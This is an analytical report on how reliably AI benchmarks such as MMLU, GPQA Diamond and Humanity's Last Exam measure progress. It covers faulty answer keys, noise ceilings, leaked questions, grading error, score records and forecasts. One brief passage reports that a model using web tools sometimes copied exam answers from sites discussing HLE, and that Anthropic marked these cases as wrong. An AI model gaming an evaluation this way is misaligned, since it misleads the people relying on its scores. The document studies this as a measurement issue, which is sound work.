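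More than 668 of HLE's questions are sound, because many revisions changed only the written solution, which isn't used in scoring. The models' scores better indicate how many questions had a flaw that mattered. On the text-only questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 9.95 points higher overall after the revisions, and 38.04 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. Unchanged questions contribute nothing to the gain on average, so the changed ones must make up about 9.95 / 38.04, or 26%, of the total. Most other models' scores imply nearly the same share. This is well above the organizers' 15.4%, though some of the changes only repaired notation.

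Some of the reported errors are also debatable. One question is about speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes tokens and a target model accepts or rejects them. Test-takers must work out what share of tokens the target would accept if both were the same model. The original answer was less than 1, because two ways of doing the calculation on a graphics chip give slightly different numbers. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory, though an engineer might defend the original.

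Models helped to identify suspect answer keys and suggest corrections, and similar models then took the revised exam, so their scores would be inflated if the experts deferred to the models too readily. However, Alibaba's own Qwen3-Max gained no more than its competitors, and the models' ranking did not change. The corrections also made the models look less overconfident. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63% to 28%, because many of the confident answers originally marked wrong were right.

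HLE probably has more wrong keys than MMLU partly because of how the organizers selected its questions. They kept questions that the best models failed, and a model that answers correctly is marked wrong if the key is wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys. Suppose also that the models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions and never give the answer in a wrong key. The filter then keeps 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, which raises the error rate from 5% to 21%. Human reviewers can remove some of the faulty questions, but in five minutes they are likely to miss many.

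The same effect can be used to find errors in an ordinary exam with little effort. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested models on statistics exams, flagged every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly and checked it by hand. In a high school exam with 25 such questions, this revealed two errors in the answer key. The method would have been little help with HLE at its release because models failed almost every question then.

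### The noise ceiling

Wrong keys limit how high any model can score. If a share *e* of the questions have wrong keys, a model that always gives the true answer scores 1 − *e*, which is the noise ceiling. A model that gets a share *a* of the correctly keyed questions right, and no marks on those with wrong keys, scores *a*(1 − *e*).

The ceiling is slightly higher if some of the faulty questions still reward the right answer. If a question has two correct options, for example, a perfect model may happen to choose the one in the key. When a perfect model earns the mark on a share *m* of the faulty questions, the ceiling is

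1 − *e*(1 − *m*)

Nobody has measured *m* for these exams. The last column below assumes, for illustration, that it is one quarter.

| Exam and source of the error rate | Faulty or disputed | Ceiling if none earn the mark | Ceiling if a quarter do |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (Gema and colleagues) | 6.5% | 93.5% | 95.1% |
| HLE, all subjects (Phan and colleagues) | 15.4% | 84.6% | 88.5% |
| HLE, biology, chemistry and health (Phan and colleagues) | 18% | 82% | 86.5% |
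| HLE, text-only chemistry and biology (FutureHouse) | 29% | 71% | 78% |
| HLE, text-only questions (from Zhai and colleagues' scores) | about 26% | 74% | 80.5% |

Progress near the top of MMLU is harder than it looks. With a ceiling of 93.5%, a model that scores 90% has answered about 96% of the sound questions correctly. To score 93%, it would have to answer 99.5% of them correctly, eliminating about six in seven of its remaining mistakes. A forecaster who gives a substantial chance to a score above 95% is therefore betting mostly that the audit overcounted errors, that good answers to unclear questions can still be marked correct, or that the answer key has leaked.

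Every ceiling in the table for the original HLE is below 90%. The organizers estimated the error rate at 15.4% from a sample of 300 questions, which gives a 95% margin of about 4 points. That puts the ceiling between 81% and 89% if no faulty question earns a mark. A forecast that some model will reach 90% on HLE therefore depends partly on whether the organizers will correct the exam and whether the corrected version will count.

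### HLE-Rolling and HLE-Diamond

Phan and colleagues began correcting HLE soon after its release. They ran a program that rewarded people for reporting errors, which closed in March 2025. In April they removed questions with confirmed errors and questions whose answers were easy to search for, replaced some of them from a backup pool, and set the exam's final size at 2,500 questions, down from 2,700. They moved the old results to a separate section of the leaderboard page.

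They have left that version unchanged and make further corrections in a separate one, HLE-Rolling, using internal checks and feedback from outside experts. In its September 17, 2026 version, they also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from their unpublished set. They want researchers to be able to switch to HLE-Rolling once the best models approach the original's noise ceiling.

HLE-Diamond is a refined set of 1,000 questions from the same two organizations, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original exam with HLE-Diamond in its Intelligence Index, an average over several tests, on October 27, 2026.

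Correcting an exam's questions makes new scores more meaningful but harder to compare with old ones. In Zhai and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.0% on the original questions and 38.8% on the corrected ones. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 39.0% on the original questions, so correcting the exam raised the score by about as much as switching to the newer model did. Comparing the older model's original score with the newer model's corrected score would show a rise of almost 17 points, about half of it due to the change of questions.

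The direction of the shift can be hard to predict. HLE-Rolling corrected keys, which raises scores, and replaced easy questions with harder ones, which lowers them. HLE-Diamond also has a different mix of questions, so switching to it might raise or lower the score of a model that reasons well but lacks obscure knowledge, even if every key in both versions were right.

To connect the two series, testers can run the same models on both versions and measure the difference. A single correction will be imprecise because the difference varies between models, and in Zhai and colleagues' tests it ranged from 7.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 11.5 for DeepSeek V3.2. A forecasting question should therefore also specify what happens if testers stop using the named version before the deadline.

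### Leaked questions

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen by accident because developers train models on huge collections of web text.

The most direct test is a parallel exam, in which experts write new questions of the same kind and difficulty and testers compare a model's scores on the old and new sets. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to a share *c* of the old questions, and would otherwise answer a share *a* correctly. It scores *c* + (1 − *c*)*a* on the old exam and *a* on the new one, so the drop is

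*c*(1 − *a*)

A model that correctly answers 80% of the questions it hasn't memorized, and has memorized a fifth of the test's answers, drops by only 4 points on new questions. If it correctly answers 95% of the questions it hasn't memorized, it could have memorized half the test and drop by only 2.5 points. A small drop for a strong model is therefore weak evidence that little has leaked, though it shows that leaks had little effect on the score.

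HLE's private questions could serve as a parallel exam, but Phan and colleagues do not publish any model's score on them. Artificial Analysis's October 2026 update to AA-Omniscience, its exam that deducts points for wrong answers, allows a rough comparison. The company removed the questions it had made public, and models scored an average of 2 points lower on a scale from −100 to 100. Leaked answers may have raised the earlier scores. But the company also removed questions that nearly every model answered correctly, added new ones and revised faulty ones, and any of these changes could lower a score. Private tests now carry 60% of the weight in the company's overall index, although HLE-Diamond is not one of them.

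Testers can also reword the old questions or change the order of the options. A model that has memorized "the answer is C" will do worse when the right answer moves to B. This takes less work than writing a new exam and keeps the subject matter the same, but rewording can make a question harder or less clear. A model that has memorized the fact behind the question, rather than the wording or the letter, may still answer correctly.

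Models also answer inconsistently when no questions have leaked, as Kelly and colleagues found with groups of related easy prompts. A tester who rewords only the questions a model got right will therefore find some new failures even without a leak. If a model has an independent 90% chance of answering correctly on each try, it will fail about a tenth of the reworded questions without having memorized anything. A fair test compares the model's average scores on the complete original and reworded sets.

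A wrong key can also help reveal a leak, because a model that reasons correctly is unlikely to arrive at the same wrong answer. Gema and colleagues compared models' scores on the sound and faulty questions in MMLU's worst subjects. Models usually did worse on the faulty ones, but in professional law and formal logic some did as well or better. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorized the answers. That is plausible for formal logic, where many keys are wrong, but the evidence from law is weaker. A common fault in the law questions is that they depend on American law without saying so, and a model that answers under American law can match the key without having seen it.

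### Sampling error

An exam's questions are a sample of all the questions its designers could have asked. A different sample would give a somewhat different score. For an accuracy *p* on *n* questions, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The top score on HLE's leaderboard is 54.8%. With 2,500 questions, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.548 × 0.452 / 2,500), or about 1.95 points. Shorter exams are much less precise:

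| Exam | Questions | Score | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,079 | 90% | 0.5 points |
| HLE | 2,500 | 54.8% | 1.95 points |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 60% | 3.0 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 90% | 4.2 points |

On GPQA Diamond, a model that scored 90% could plausibly have scored 86% or 94% on another set of equally difficult questions. That range does not account for wrong answer keys or leaked questions, whose effects would not average out however many questions the exam had.

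HLE's leaderboard accounts for sampling error by ranking one model above another only if the bottom of the first model's range is higher than the top of the second's. Five models with scores from 44.3% to 46.5% therefore share second place.

This rule is stricter than it needs to be, because the models answer the same questions. Suppose only one of two models is right on 250 of the 2,500 questions, the higher scorer on 150 of them and the other on 100. The higher scorer leads by 2 points. Treating the scores as independent gives a margin of error of about 2.8 points on that lead, so it could be luck. But the questions that both models got right or both got wrong don't help show which is better. Counting only the other 250 gives a margin of about 1.2 points, so the lead is probably real.

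Sampling error also complicates forecasts of the state of the art, because the best score is the highest of several uncertain ones. If five models would each score 90% on an unlimited supply of questions like those in GPQA Diamond, and their errors were independent, the highest of their scores on the exam itself would average about 92.5%. In practice their errors partly coincide, so the effect is smaller. Still, the record tends to rise a little as more models take the exam, even if none is better than the last.

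### Prompts, settings and graders

Two testers can also get different scores from the same model on the same questions. In the MMLU-Pro team's tests, rewording the prompt typically moved MMLU scores by 4 or 5 points, several times the exam's sampling error. Artificial Analysis tries to limit such differences by giving every model the same instructions with no solved examples. It sets output randomness to zero for most models that don't reason before answering, and to a moderate level for those that do, unless the developer recommends otherwise. If a provider's system fails to return an answer, Artificial Analysis retries up to 30 times. It notes that a model's score may be slightly lower if the provider blocks a question outright.

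The amount of reasoning a model does can matter more than the prompt. On Artificial Analysis's overall index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, where each task costs ten times as much. Testers also differ in how often they ask each question. Zhai and colleagues averaged five tries per question, while Artificial Analysis runs HLE-Diamond once. Repeating the questions reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers, but not the error from using a limited set of questions.

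Exams with written answers need a grader, and graders make mistakes of two kinds. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for their combined effect. Let *θ* be the model's true accuracy, *s* the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and *α* the share of wrong answers that it accepts by mistake. The measured accuracy is then

*r* = *sθ* + *α*(1 − *θ*)

A grader that accepts 97% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones would report 6.8% for a model whose true accuracy is 5%, because almost all the answers are wrong and it accepts some of them. It would report 87.5% for a model at 90%, mainly because it rejects some right answers. This makes weak models look better and strong ones look worse, which understates progress between them. Adding questions does not correct this bias. If testers know both acceptance rates, for example from checking a sample of answers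 by hand, they can recover the true accuracy as (*r* − *α*) / (*s* − *α*), where *r* is the reported accuracy and *s* and *α* are the shares of right and wrong answers the grader accepts.

A stricter check on exam problems passes fewer bad ones but rejects more good ones. *VeRA* (2026) tested an AI judge on 50 problems from AIME, an American high school mathematics competition. For each problem, the judge was given five proposed answers, two correct and three altered, and the problem passed if the judge classified enough of them correctly. Compared with human judgments, requiring four correct classifications wrongly passed one problem and wrongly rejected three. Requiring all five wrongly passed none but rejected 14 good problems.

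On HLE, graders are most likely to differ on borderline answers, such as a number rounded more coarsely than the answer key. The organizers therefore ask anyone reporting a score to state the grading model and prompt.

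## The record of best scores since 2020

The best score reached 90% on MMLU in December 2023 and on both MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond in November 2025. The best score without tools on HLE rose from 8.0% in January 2025 to 56.8% in April 2026. Developers measured most of these records themselves and chose their own prompts and settings.

### MMLU

Hendrycks and colleagues measured the first two scores below, and the developers reported the others. None of the models used tools.

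| Date | Model | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 43.9% | Five solved examples |
| September 2020 | UnifiedQA (Allen Institute for AI) | 48.9% | Fine-tuned on other question sets |
| December 2021 | Gopher (DeepMind) | 60.0% | Five solved examples |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 67.5% | Five solved examples |
| April 2022 | PaLM (Google) | 69.3% | Five solved examples |
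| October 2022 | Flan-PaLM (Google) | 75.2% | Five examples, written reasoning, vote among several answers |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 86.4% | Five solved examples |
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra (Google) | 90.0% | Written reasoning, vote among 32 answers |
| September 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | 92.3% | Written reasoning, one answer |

Gemini Ultra passed 90% only when Google had it reason through each question 32 times and used the most common answer if enough of the answers agreed. If too few agreed, Google used the single answer the model gave when it always picked the most probable next token. GPT-4 scored 87.3% with this method. But when both models were shown five solved examples and answered without reasoning first, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and Gemini Ultra 83.7%. Which model held the record at the end of 2023 therefore depends on the method.

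By September 2024 the method mattered less. OpenAI's o1 scored 92.3% on MMLU with one answer per question, about one percentage point below the 93.5% noise ceiling implied by the audit of the benchmark's questions.

### MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond

These scores are also without tools:

| Exam | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | June 2024 | GPT-4o | 72.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 84.0% |
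| MMLU-Pro | November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 | about 90% |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | GPT-4 | 39% |
| GPQA Diamond | March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 50.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | September 2024 | o1 | 77.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 91.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 94.4% |
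| GPQA Diamond | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% |

All the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The MMLU-Pro results for November 2025 come from Artificial Analysis, which tested both models itself. The GPQA Diamond scores come mostly from the models' developers. Gemini 3 Pro's score appears in Google's launch chart, which *Bluesky Thread* (2025) reproduces. GPT-5.4 Pro's score appears in *GPQA Diamond*, There's AI For That's list of published results.

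The record for spring 2025 is open to dispute. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025) gives 84.0% for a single attempt, ahead of Grok 3 Beta at 80.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 78.2%, but with multiple attempts Claude reached 84.8% and Grok 84.6%. OpenAI had announced 87.7% for a preview of o3 in December 2024, but the version it released in April 2025 scored 83.3%. A forecasting question about this date would have needed rules on repeated attempts and unreleased models.

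GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so the latest gains, from 91.9% to 96.0%, amount to about eight more correct answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the model's best result at any effort setting, which makes a lucky score more likely. The same page gives 95.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, one or two questions short of 96.0%.

Safety filters have made some recent scores harder to interpret. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, refuses some biology and chemistry questions, and Anthropic offers a fallback that sends them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The testing company Vals AI used the fallback and recorded 93.2% on GPQA Diamond. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the score drops to 55.6% if refusals count as failures. Neither score is a good measure of what Fable 5 knows, because the lower one counts refusals as wrong answers and the higher one includes about 38 points earned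 by Opus 4.8.

### Humanity's Last Exam

This table lists HLE scores with and without tools separately. Not every row was a record:

| Date | Model or system | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | GPT-4o | 2.7% | — |
| January 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | — |
| February 2025 | OpenAI's deep research | — | 26.6% |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.8% | — |
| July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 34.8% | — |
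| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% | — |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5% | 45.8% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0% | 53.0% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 48.4% | — |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | — | 57.2% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | — | 65.0% |
| December 2026 | Top of Scale AI's leaderboard | 54.8% | — |

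The exam's organizers measured the scores for GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-5, using the same procedure for all three. Most of the other scores come from developers. The two sources can agree closely. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google reported 37.5% and the organizers' website lists 38.3%, a difference well within the sampling error.

Similar model names have caused confusion. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam — which its creators say is the toughest* credits Gemini 3 with 48.4%, but that score belongs to Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that does much more computing per question. The standard Gemini 3 Pro scored about 11 points less. Google took Gemini 3 Pro's score from Scale AI's leaderboard but computed Deep Think's itself, according to its *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation*. Another source of confusion, according to Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, is that published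 lists often mix scores on the full exam with scores on its text-only questions.

The best scores in independent tests in 2026 were somewhat lower than those developers reported. In May, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 46% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 45% in tests by Artificial Analysis, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*. In June, Fable 5 scored 53% despite refusing 9% of the questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* called this the highest score yet recorded, although Anthropic had reported 56.8% for Mythos Preview two months earlier. Few outsiders could repeat that test because Mythos Preview was not generally available.

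The tool-assisted score rose only from 64.7% to 65.0% between April and September 2026. The exam's noise ceiling may have limited the gain, and safety filters may also have lowered the later model's score. The figures alone are not enough to tell which mattered more.

When Artificial Analysis introduced HLE-Diamond, the refined 1,000-question version of the exam, on October 27, 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60%, all without tools. A day later, Artificial Analysis reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 4 points below GPT-6 Astra on HLE-Diamond without tools, although it had scored 8 points higher on the original exam with tools.

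Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on HLE-Diamond's reasoning questions. On the knowledge questions, Opus 5.5 scored 58% and GPT-6 Astra 50%, which explains the whole difference between them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model whose developer planned to release its weights, scored 37% on the exam.

Models have also become less overconfident on the original HLE. Phan and colleagues measured a calibration error of 89% for GPT-4o. The top model on the December 2026 leaderboard has an error of 39%, and the second-ranked model has 20%.

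### Three ways to measure speed

The simplest measure of speed is percentage points per year. It treats a rise from 50% to 60% as equal to a rise from 89% to 99%, although the second removes ten of every eleven remaining errors. Log-odds give more weight to gains near the top. For an accuracy *p*, the log-odds are

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The fraction inside the logarithm is the number of right answers per wrong one. This ratio is about 2.1 at Chinchilla's MMLU score of 67.5%, 6.4 at GPT-4's 86.4%, and 9 at 90%. The rise from 67.5% to 86.4% tripled the ratio, a gain of 1.12 in log-odds. The rise from 86.4% to 90% increased it by about 42%, a gain of 0.35.

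Dividing each gain by the time it took gives these rates for MMLU:

| Period | Change in best score | Log-odds gain | Points per year | Log-odds per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 to March 2022 | 48.9% to 67.5% | 0.77 | 12.0 | 0.50 |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 67.5% to 86.4% | 1.12 | 19.7 | 1.17 |
| March to December 2023 | 86.4% to 90.0% | 0.35 | 4.9 | 0.48 |
| December 2023 to September 2024 | 90.0% to 92.3% | 0.29 | 3.0 | 0.37 |

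Best scores rose fastest in the year before GPT-4, whether measured in percentage points or log-odds. Progress in the rest of 2023 was less than half as fast as in 2020–2022 in percentage points, but almost exactly as fast in log-odds. Google's voting method accounts for some of the gain after GPT-4, since GPT-4 also gained about 0.08 log-odds when tested that way.

The wrong answer keys also affect these rates. If the highest possible score is 93.5% and log-odds are computed only on the sound questions, the last two rates rise to about 1.0 and 1.4 per year, and the apparent slowdown largely disappears. But the corrected rates depend heavily on the assumed maximum, and both are about 0.8 if it is 95.1%.

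HLE shows the opposite pattern, with progress speeding up in points but slowing a little in log-odds. The best score of a standard model rose from 8.0% to 37.5% between January and November 2025, or 36 points per year, and then to 56.8% by April 2026, or about 50 points per year. In log-odds, the rate fell from 2.4 per year to about 2.0. Log-odds stretch out gains near 0% as well as near 100%, so HLE's early climb out of single figures is a large gain on that scale. Part of that climb came from the way the organizers had filtered the questions.

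A third measure is the time from an exam's release to a score of 90%:

| Exam | Change used for the rates | Points per year | Log-odds per year | Release to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.9% to 90.0% | 13 | 0.7 | 39 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 39% to 91.9% | 26 | 1.4 | 24 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 72.6% to about 90% | 12 | 0.8 | 17 months |
| HLE, without tools | 8.0% to 56.8% | 41 | 2.3 | Not reached after 22 months |

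The times in the last column depend heavily on each exam's starting score, so the apparent speedup on later exams may be misleading. MMLU-Pro took only 17 months to reach 90% because GPT-4o already scored 72.6% when the exam was released. MMLU, the exam it replaced, took about 14 months to go from a similar score (72.2%, by Flan-PaLM without voting) to 90%, which is slightly faster. Scores on the original version of HLE may never reach 90% because some of its questions are faulty.

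Log-odds do not make different exams comparable either. Steady progress would appear as a straight line in log-odds if all of an exam's questions were equally hard, but real exams mix easy and hard ones. Between June 2024 and November 2025, largely the same series of models gained about 1.4 log-odds per year on GPQA Diamond but 0.8 on MMLU-Pro. Lucky guesses also make early gains look smaller. Correcting for guessing raises the 2020–2022 gain on MMLU from 0.50 to 0.66 log-odds per year.

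A claim that progress on an exam is slowing therefore means little unless it specifies whether progress is measured in percentage points or log-odds. Log-odds are better for comparing gains at different score levels on the same exam. Percentage points are easier to understand, and most forecasting questions use them.

### What caused the main jumps

DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla provide the clearest evidence about larger models and more data. Each took about the same amount of computing to train, but Chinchilla scored 7.5 points higher on MMLU. It had 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) to Gopher's 280 billion, but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text rather than 300 billion. Google's PaLM then used about four times as much computing as Chinchilla and scored less than 2 points higher, which suggests that it was trained on too little text to benefit from much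 of its size.

The reason Gopher beat GPT-3 by 16 points is less clear. Gopher had 1.6 times as many parameters and was trained on about as many tokens, but DeepMind also selected its training text differently, with many more books. No published experiment separates the effects of model size and training text.

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many different tasks written as instructions. Google tuned PaLM on about 1,800 tasks, none of them from MMLU, to make Flan-PaLM. This raised the model's MMLU score from 69.3% to 72.2% with the same kind of prompt. Having the model write out its reasoning and choosing its most common answer over several attempts added another 3 points. Instruction tuning therefore raised exam scores modestly, though it made models much easier to use.

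The largest jump, to GPT-4's 86.4%, has the least certain cause because OpenAI disclosed neither the model's size nor its training data. OpenAI did test the model on multiple-choice questions from a range of exams before and after training it on human ratings of its answers. The model averaged 73.7% before and 74.0% after, so its ability to pass exams came almost entirely from the earlier training on text. People outside the company don't know whether more computing, better data or exam-like material in the data contributed most.

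The next big gains came from models that reason at length before answering. OpenAI trained its o-series, starting with o1, with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought. In the basic version of this method, a model attempts problems with checkable answers many times, and training makes the reasoning that ended in correct answers more likely. OpenAI reported GPQA Diamond scores of 50.6% for GPT-4o and 77.3% for o1, but did not say what else differed between the two models.

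DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published better evidence. Its R1 and V3 models grew out of the same base model, and R1 had much more reinforcement learning on reasoning:

| Exam | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.5% | 90.8% | 2.3 | 0.25 |
| MMLU-Pro | 75.9% | 84.0% | 8.1 | 0.51 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1% | 71.5% | 12.4 | 0.55 |

The gain was smallest on MMLU, even in log-odds, which fits the earlier finding that written reasoning helps little on that exam. Google's results table from March 2025 also suggests that training models to reason in writing helps on GPQA Diamond and HLE. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large model without this training, scored 71.4% on GPQA Diamond and 6.4% on HLE. The smaller o3-mini, which had the training, scored 79.7% and 14.0%, although its HLE score covers only text questions.

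Other comparisons of old and new models are much weaker evidence of how much reasoning raises scores. Google's *Gemma 4 31B* reports 84.3% on GPQA Diamond for that new open-weight model and 42.4% for Gemma 3 27B, an older one of similar size. Only the new model reasoned before answering, but Google had also changed the design and the training data, so these scores don't show how much of the 42-point gain came from reasoning.

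Developers can also raise a score by letting a model do more computing per question. In July 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21.6% on HLE, while Deep Think, a version that follows several lines of reasoning in parallel, scored 34.8%, according to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*. Google had trained Deep Think further to use the extra reasoning, so computing may not explain the whole 13-point gap. Still, the record partly depends on how much computing a developer is willing to pay for per answer.

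*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* grouped models' HLE answers by length and found that accuracy rose steadily with each doubling, up to about 16,000 tokens, and then fell. Longer reasoning could be leading models to abandon right answers, or models could equally be writing the most on the questions that are hardest for them. To tell which, testers would have to vary the limit on reasoning length for the same questions.

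The effect of tools is easier to isolate, because testers can run the same model with and without them. Mythos Preview gained 7.9 points on HLE with tools, and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 13. However, according to a summary of Anthropic's system card, Mythos Preview's test with tools let it search the web, use code, condense its notes every 50,000 tokens and continue for up to 3 million tokens, so some of its gain may come from working longer on each question.

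A model with web access might also find the exam's answers online. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss HLE, had Claude Opus 4.6 read every transcript, and marked an answer wrong if the model had taken it from such a source. Anthropic (2026) lowered Opus 4.6's own score from 53.1% to 53.0% after an improved check flagged three more cases. This small correction covers only the cheating that the check could recognize.

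A model can gain points by guessing more often. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its score after deducting for errors was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error. On an exam like HLE, which does not penalize wrong answers, the same change would raise the score.

### Exams that testers have stopped using

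Artificial Analysis now lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and the original HLE as legacy evaluations, along with two mathematics tests. GPQA Diamond and HLE were still part of its overall index in June 2026, when it tested Claude Fable 5. The original MMLU is not on the legacy list, although a short multilingual version, Global-MMLU-Lite, is still used to compare languages.

GPQA Diamond was retired because it was saturated. Anthropic already considered it saturated when Mythos 5 scored 94%, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities*. The original HLE was not saturated when Artificial Analysis switched to HLE-Diamond. The original's best scores without tools were still in the fifties, below even the lowest estimates of its noise ceiling, and it still separated the leading models.

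Developers are moving away from the older exams at different speeds. In September 2026, OpenAI still published GPQA Diamond and HLE scores for GPT-6 Astra. Google DeepMind's results table for Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon mostly covers longer tasks, such as programming, using a computer and running a simulated business, and has no row for MMLU, GPQA or HLE. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) likewise opens with projects, including a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem completed in 30 hours.

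HLE-Diamond still makes up 10% of Artificial Analysis' index, which Fable 5.2 led in November 2026 with a score of 65. But an overall index score cannot extend the record for a single exam. Once testers stop running an exam, its best score stops changing even if later models improve, so a flat line at the end of one of these records may mean only that nobody has tested the newest models.

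## The forecasts of MMLU commissioned from 2021, and how they fared

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley whose research group had worked on MMLU, commissioned forecasts of the best score on the exam as of June 30 in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The forecasters worked through Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate predictions. They greatly underestimated progress in each of the first two years. Steinhardt and forecasters on Metaculus made separate forecasts in July 2022 and came within five points of the 2023 result.

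### The 2021 contest

The contest covered four benchmarks. Besides MMLU, it included MATH, a set of high school competition problems that require a worked-out answer instead of a multiple-choice selection. The other two tested vision. Something Something v2 measures how well a model recognizes actions in short videos, and the CIFAR-10 question was about classifying images altered slightly to fool the model.

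Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, funded the forecasts. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, spread over the four years and shared among 60 to 70 participants. That averages about $80 per person per benchmark, or $20 per yearly question. Hypermind typically pays by a proper scoring rule, so participants had a reason to report what they believed, but the small prizes gave them little reason to spend a day researching their forecasts.

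Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* reproduces the rules for settling the MMLU question. The result is the highest score reported by June 30, in a paper or through an AI company's official channels. The model need not be available to the public, but its developers must not have trained it specifically on MMLU data. The benchmark's leaderboard settles doubtful cases. The rules set no limits on prompting, repeated attempts or tools. For MATH, Steinhardt decided ambiguous cases.

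Participants entered a probability distribution, but Hypermind's site restricted its shape. On some questions, the site also capped the standard deviation, a measure of the distribution's spread. As a result, participants could not always assign a meaningful probability to very high scores.

### The results for June 2022

| Benchmark | Hypermind forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
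| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MMLU and MATH results were both above the crowd's 90% intervals. A 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th, so a calibrated forecaster should miss it one time in ten. If the four results were independent, such a forecaster would miss two or more about 5% of the time. They were not fully independent, since improvements in language models help with both exams.

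The forecast for MMLU was less careless than it now looks, because in August 2021 the record had not moved for most of a year. In the leaderboard scores that Steinhardt listed a year later, the best result before the contest was 53.9%, by a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, and no new model appears between October 2020 and December 2021. The crowd expected the record to rise by about 3 points, but it rose by almost 14. DeepMind's Gopher passed the forecast in December 2021, and Chinchilla added another 7.5 points in March 2022.

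The official result was Chinchilla's 67.5%, the top score on the leaderboard. Google's PaLM had scored 69.3% in April 2022, and counting it would have made the forecast error slightly larger.

The MATH result depended on when Google released Minerva, a version of PaLM with extra training on mathematical and scientific text. Google released it on June 30 itself, and until then the record was about 7%. If Google had waited a day, the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, and Steinhardt would have had only one serious miss to explain. The large error on MATH is therefore a poor measure of how far off the crowd was on a typical day that year, but it does show that the crowd gave almost no weight to a jump of this size.

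### The forecasts for June 2023

In 2021 the Hypermind crowd forecast a score of 52% on MATH for 2025. Steinhardt thought this was bold, and wrote that he would be "pretty impressed" by a model that solved more than half of the problems. After Minerva did so three years early, he suspected that most machine learning researchers would have been even further off, but he could not check because hardly any of them had written down a prediction. One person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

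He therefore published his own forecasts for the following June, in Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022), and urged other researchers to do the same. They came from a one-hour session in which his research group listed considerations, looked up figures, made individual forecasts, discussed them and revised them. The medians in July 2022 were:

| Exam | Hypermind | Steinhardt | Metaculus | Result in June 2023 |
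|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 72.5% | 82% | 83% | 86.4% |
| MATH | 64.1% | 73% | 74% | 69.6% |

The Metaculus median for MMLU comes from a reader's comment on *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. Steinhardt described the Metaculus crowd's forecast as very similar to his own.

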